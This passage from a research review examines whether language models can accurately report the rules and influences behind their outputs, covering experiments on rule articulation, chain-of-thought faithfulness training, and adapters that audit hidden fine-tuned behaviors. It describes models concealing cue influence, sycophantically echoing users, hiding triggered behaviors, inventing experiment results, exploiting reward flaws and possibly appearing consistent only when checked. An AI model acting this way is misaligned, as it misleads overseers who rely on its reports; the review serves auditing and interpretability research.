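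What a statement captures also depends on its reader. One of the best criteria for jokes was how likely a joke is to go viral, but this helps only a judge that already has some idea of what people share. If a judge knew a community's taste perfectly, "these readers will like it" would be a complete criterion. Length matters too, because a statement of unlimited length could list the full model's parameters.

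Two people read texts that the full model rated much higher than the articulated model did. They often noticed clear writing, a twist or novelty. These qualities are easy to name, but a judge that reads one story at a time has no information about how often a community has seen an idea before. The full model was trained on thousands of that community's stories. Some of the gap between the two models' ratings may therefore reflect missing context, though criteria based on the readers' descriptions closed little of the gap.

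The gap was generally larger when more people took part in a judgment (a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks). Experts' selections were the easiest to capture in words, and community votes were the hardest. This fits Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, but the evidence is indirect because the tasks differ in many other ways.

### Asking a model for the rule it uses

The full models only output scores, and the criteria came from the labeled texts, so the study doesn't test what a model can report about its own judgments. Other researchers have taught models a rule through examples and then asked the models to state it. Because they chose the rules, they know each one can be stated briefly.

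Ma and Xu (2025), in *Implicit In-Context Learning*, gave two older OpenAI models, o3-mini and GPT-4o, paragraphs containing nouns from an invented language. Some nouns formed their plural with "-ka", and the rest had irregular endings. The models then had to form plurals of new nouns and explain their choices. When five of the nine example nouns were regular, o3-mini used "-ka" 76% of the time and named it as the regular ending in 10 of 15 runs. GPT-4o used it 42% of the time but never correctly named it. With only three regular nouns, o3-mini named the ending in 7 runs, and it tended to use the ending more in those runs (a correlation of 0.66).

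Another of their experiments shows why a model that uses a pattern may not have learned an unstated rule. In a second invented language, certain words could appear only after certain markers. GPT-4o accepted about 60% of correct sentences and no incorrect ones, but it couldn't explain which words went with which markers. It may have just recognized familiar phrases, since the language had only twelve valid phrases and the model had seen 24 example sentences. In many runs, o3-mini's explanation was that it had no general rule and had compared each sentence with the examples. This fits its behavior, since it rejected nearly every new sentence.

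A model can also state the rule it uses and still be wrong about the task. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, gave GPT-4 sets of colored shapes, each shape labeled as "wudsy" or not, and asked what the word meant. For 34 rules built from words such as "and", "or" and "not", 96.3% of GPT-4's labels agreed with the rule it stated. Yet its final statement was equivalent to the true rule in only 44.1% of cases. When the true rule was "blue or small", for example, GPT-4 answered that small triangles and rectangles were wudsy. It found none of the 78 rules that depended on other objects in the set, such as "the same shape as a yellow object".

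The labels closely matched the stated rules, but the prompt asked for the rule before the labels, so GPT-4 could simply have followed what it had just written. It got 98.7% of its later labels right when it didn't have to state a rule and 93.4% when it did, which implies roughly 8 errors versus 42. GPT-4 may have picked up patterns that it left out of its stated rules, or writing down a wrong rule may have caused the extra errors.

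Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models in text games with hidden rules. In one game, a guardian's class determines the size of the weapon that defeats it, and its role determines the color. The models read accounts of earlier quests, then had to find the right weapon for a new guardian in as few attempts as possible and, separately, state the rule. Across 48 combinations of model and game, success at playing correlated with success at stating the rule at 0.54, compared with 0.85 for seven human participants. Some of the models' correlation could come from differences in game difficulty or model ability, since each data point is an average over many rounds.

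Some models, especially Gemini 3.1 Flash, played fairly well although their stated rules were almost always wrong. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the models were copying answers from the examples, which would explain this result without tacit knowledge. In one game, two other models did best with only some of the examples, when few weapons had appeared and copying one was likely to work. They did worse once there were enough examples to identify the rule. This is good evidence of copying in that game, but the researchers didn't run the test on Gemini.

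In all these experiments, someone could have stated the rule in a sentence, so the failures are evidence about the models, not about language. To find a rule that nobody can state, researchers would need to ask a model for the criteria behind its judgments and also search for better ones. If the criteria found by searching predicted the judgments much better than the model's own did, the model would have failed to state something that can be put into words. If both sets fell far short of predicting the judgments, the rule would be a candidate for one that can't be put into words. Story upvotes would be a good place to start, because the full model kept an advantage there (0.737 against 0.703) even after the researchers subtracted the spurious cues from its score and added the extra criteria to the articulated model.

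## Can training make self-reports say more?

Those models had no special training in stating their rules, so they may have failed for lack of practice. If a little training makes a model report an influence accurately without changing its behavior much, its earlier failure to report it was more a habit than an inability. Ferrara's smaller models, for example, named the pain state after training on 80 tasks. A failed attempt at training is weaker evidence that a model can't report an influence, because another method might have worked.

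### Describing internal facts

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to answer three kinds of question about a network. Researchers can get the answer to each without asking the model:

- What kind of text activates a given direction in the network's activations? A direction that responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" might have the description "city names". The answers came from a public collection of labels.
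- What happens if someone replaces one activation with the corresponding one from another sentence? Copying from "Rome is the capital of" into "Paris is the capital of" might change the answer from France to Italy. The researchers made the swap and recorded the result.
- What happens if someone removes a hint, such as "Hint: B", from a multiple-choice question? The researchers ran the question again without it.

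For the second and third questions, the table shows how often each model's whole prediction about Qwen3-8B was right.

| Change | Trained Qwen3-8B | Trained Llama-3.1-8B | Untrained Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing an activation | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Removing a hint | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |

Before training, Qwen predicted only 8.6% of the time that removing the hint would change its answer, although the researchers had chosen questions where it did so about half the time. Training largely corrected this underestimate.

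Qwen's lead over Llama is evidence of privileged access, although self-simulation could produce it without any insight into reasons.

The advantage seems to come largely from compatible activations. Llama 3 8B scored 77 out of 100 at describing directions in its successor, Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 76 at describing its own. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored only 64 at describing the same model's directions, but 74 after the researchers fitted a translation between the two models' activations.

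Li and colleagues' trained models also described the original network rather than the slightly different one that training had produced, so their descriptions were not strictly self-reports.

### Rewarding reasoning that helps a reader predict

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, by Hase and Potts, trains the chain of thought itself. Its reward is based on simulatability, and the method repeats five steps:

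1. The researchers pair each question with a changed version. This is either the same question without a planted cue or a related question written by a language model.
2. The model under training answers both, with a chain of thought.
3. A second model, the simulator, reads the first answer and its reasoning, then predicts the second answer. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is right.
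4. If it is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning, for example to say openly that the cue influenced it. It gets up to ten attempts to produce a version that leads the simulator to the right prediction.
5. Training makes the successful reasoning more likely and the unsuccessful reasoning less likely. Examples get different weights depending on whether the reasoning helped or misled the simulator, compared with seeing the answer alone.

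The method penalizes a model only for reasoning that misleads a reader about whether a cue mattered, not for following the cue. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat a husband's donut and suggests that it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed and presented this as its own moral judgment. After training, it argued that eating the donut was wrong, then wrote that it would adjust its response to fit the user's view, and gave the same answer as before.

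To score the results, Hase and Potts use the *G-mean*:

G-mean = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers cleared)

Across four datasets, training raised the G-mean for gpt-oss-120b by 31 to 48 points. A monitor that never reports an influence scores zero on this measure, even if influence is rare. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the monitor's detection rate rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms in under 3% of uninfluenced cases.

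Some of this ability existed before training. Describing the test in the prompt made Qwen3-235B noticeably better at disclosing cues, although training still beat the best prompt by 25 points. This supports the view that the omissions are partly a habit.

The gains carried over to new cues of the same general kind, but not to cues against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. Qwen3-235B's G-mean rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favor of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one.

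Training on cues also did not help with the related questions written by a language model, and training on those questions did not help with cues. Direct training on the related questions raised the simulator's accuracy by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, the improvement came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict, and the reasoning gave no added help. A model can therefore earn a reward for predictability without disclosing anything more.

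### Explanations that became specific and wrong

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues trained models on surprising behaviors from real conversations, with no planted cues. To find the cause of each behavior, an investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, edited the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measured how often the behavior still occurred.

In one case, Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. When *Phineas and Ferb* was at the top of the list, the model picked it in 30 of 30 responses, citing the show's popularity in its chain of thought. It picked the show in only 4 of 30 responses when the show was at the end.

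Each investigation yields claims that a particular edit would change the behavior. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the behavior's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed it by at most 15. Claude Opus 4.8 judged such claims about Gemma 3 27B from the transcript alone with an AUC of 0.814. Access to natural language autoencoders, activation oracles or another tool for reading activations did not improve the AUC, which ranged from 0.808 to 0.812. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behavior, but described one as causing the other for only 0.6% of the true claims.

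Karvonen and colleagues then trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B, in two ways. The first taught each model to answer yes or no to claims about its own behavior. On new investigations, including some from a different source of prompts, both models came within 0.03 AUC of Opus 4.8. The larger model had investigated itself, so its improvement can't come only from a stronger model's knowledge.

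In the second, the models learned to write the investigator's full explanation, with causes, supporting experiments and rejected hypotheses. The researchers gave these explanations to the same five simulators, from Gemma 3 12B to Opus 4.8, that had gained nothing from untrained models' explanations. The weaker simulators became more accurate, but the stronger ones became less accurate because the new explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often false.

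The format of the training text may have contributed, because it included measured results, such as how often the model made an error after each edit. A model that learns to imitate such a report can produce plausible results for experiments that nobody ran. A strong simulator can already predict fairly well from the transcript, so relying on these made-up results can worsen its predictions more than a weak simulator's.

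A separate test with planted opinions shows that an apparent improvement can be misleading. Users asked for a moral judgment and added their own view, and the researchers checked whether the model's explanation attributed its answer to that view.

| Qwen3-8B | When the opinion mattered | When it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation blames the opinion, before training | 1% | 1% |
| Explanation blames the opinion, after training | 84% | 82% |
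| Yes-or-no answer blames the opinion, after separate training | 82% | 9% |

After training, Qwen3-8B's explanations carry only about 0.0005 bits about whether the opinion mattered, if both cases are equally common, while its yes-or-no answers carry about 0.44 bits. The model could therefore learn to express the information in yes-or-no answers while its explanations cited the opinion more often but became hardly more informative. A hint test that counted only admissions would show a rise in faithfulness from 1% to 84%. The larger model's explanations did improve, citing the opinion as a cause in 61% of cases where it mattered and 31% where it didn't.

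Training on explanations may still work despite these results. The investigator's explanations were sometimes incomplete or wrong, and the transcripts were long and contained several possible causes of the behavior. When a case had a single clear trigger, the models named it more often after training, but the same pipeline produced both the training data and the test.

### Drawing out hidden behavior

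Other researchers train a model to report what it learned during fine-tuning. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes introspection adapters, small sets of added weights that developers train once, across many models with known behaviors, and then attach to a new model. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) instead train a separate adapter for each model they want to audit. They call it SAR.

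They first compare the model's average activations on its fine-tuning data with those on ordinary prompts. The difference gives a direction v that should represent the acquired behavior. They then train the adapter on general questions, such as whether anything is unusual about the model's responses, with the loss

L = L_text + λ_A · L_align + λ_S · L_stable

The first term keeps the answers fluent. The second moves the activations toward v while the model answers. The third keeps the model describing the behavior in English instead of performing it, since a model trained to switch to French might otherwise answer in French.

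The researchers tested seven hidden behaviors and one control model without any, asking each model 100 questions, five times each. A question counted as a hit if at least one of its five answers described the target behavior. SAR's hit rate averaged 0.66, and the introspection adapter's averaged 0.39. On four fine-tuned Gemma models, plain questioning averaged 0.14 and SAR averaged 0.62.

One hit in five tries is a generous standard. Five independent answers, each with only a 19% chance of being right, would still give a hit rate of about 0.66. An auditor would also see the wrong answers, and 29% of SAR's answers described a distinctive behavior that didn't match the target, compared with 59% for the introspection adapter. Even correct reports often included a made-up trigger. For example, a model that switched to French after a rare marker might report doing so when a user greeted it in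 Spanish.

The training questions may encourage such inventions. In one, the prepared start of the answer is "Yes. One thing a user might find unusual is", which presupposes there is something to report.

Some reports also went beyond the training data. A model trained to give false answers to trivia questions correctly reported a general tendency to say untrue things. An automated judge classified 420 of the model's 500 answers as broad reports, but independent raters agreed with only about 30% of the judge's "broad" labels across the three behaviors they checked.

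SAR's successes show that the model can describe the acquired behavior once something activates the right direction. They are weaker evidence that it could have done so unaided, because the researchers had extracted that direction from its training data and built it into the adapter.

### The case for self-consistency

Pres and colleagues propose treating all such training as one problem, making a model's descriptions and behavior agree. Let φ be 0 when a description matches the behavior it is about and −1 when it doesn't. Developers would then maximize

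usual training objective + λ · (average of φ)

where λ sets the importance of agreement. The main attraction is that nobody has to write down the true reason for each answer. It is often easier to check whether two outputs fit together than to specify the right output, and a language model can do much of the checking. Li's essay *Introspective Interpretability* adds a practical advantage, that ordinary users could ask follow-up questions in the same chat instead of needing specialist tools.

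Training could make the essay grader's self-reports match its grading without making them more informative. It could teach the grader to mention length, or to stop rewarding length so that its explanations about clarity become true. Both would be improvements, but only the first adds information to the reports. Training could also teach the grader to attribute its grades to "overall quality", which is too vague for any grade to contradict.

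Pres and colleagues acknowledge the risk of such empty solutions and suggest keeping a reward for helpful, specific answers. They also warn that plausible explanations easily persuade people, so human approval is a poor measure of φ. A model could also learn to appear consistent when its input suggests it is being checked. Consistent behavior can still be bad. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) found that training for consistency reduced some failures, such as exploiting flaws in a reward, but strengthened sycophancy.

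There is also no fixed set of correct explanations to train on. As *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out, the right explanation depends on the model's own decisions, which can change during training.

### Telling accurate reports from plausible ones

That problem also provides a test when training changes a model's behavior but the labels stay fixed. A model that imitates its labels should repeat the old ones, while a model that reports accurately should describe its new behavior. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3-8B to predict how its answers would change if a cue were removed, using labels from before training. A penalty kept its behavior close but not identical to the original.

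Where the old labels and the new behavior disagreed, the explanations matched the new behavior 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgments and 63% for refusals. Without the penalty, they matched the old labels better. Similar training can therefore produce explanations that follow the model's new behavior or explanations that follow the old labels, and a developer can't tell which from a high score against the labels.

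Guo and colleagues also changed the model's activations and compared the effects on its answer and its explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89 in the model with the penalty and 0.53 in the model without it. This suggests that the explanation had come to depend on much of the same processing as the answer.

Kutsyk and Zieliński ran a similar check with SAR at different stages of fine-tuning. The hit rate was at most 0.08 when the model had barely learned to switch to French, and above 0.50 once it switched reliably. A report that only summarized the fine-tuning data should have appeared at every stage.

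Scores also need to be compared with a baseline that ignores the individual case. If an edit changes a model's answer only 5% of the time, always predicting "no change" is right 95% of the time. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) therefore counts only the improvement over such a rule. Even current models make simple mistakes when predicting such changes. GPT-5.5 predicted that a misleading statement in a mathematics problem would not affect its answer, but the statement changed the answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten attempts.

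Training improved the scores of three families of open models, but Zeng and colleagues doubt that the gains consistently came from privileged access. Li and colleagues found such access in two models, but Karvonen and colleagues found none in the same two. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that varied questions require more training before it appears. Whether models have privileged access matters for theories of introspection, but a report can be accurate and useful even if an outsider with the same data could have written it.

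Most of these checks name the possible influence in the question, for example by asking whether the answer would change without a particular hint. The teacher with the essay grader didn't know to ask about length. A harder test would use several graders, with padded essays to confirm that some reward length and others don't. Researchers would train every grader to disclose planted cues, without ever mentioning length, and then ask each an open question about its grades. If only the graders that reward length named it, the training would have taught them to report an influence that nobody had pointed out.
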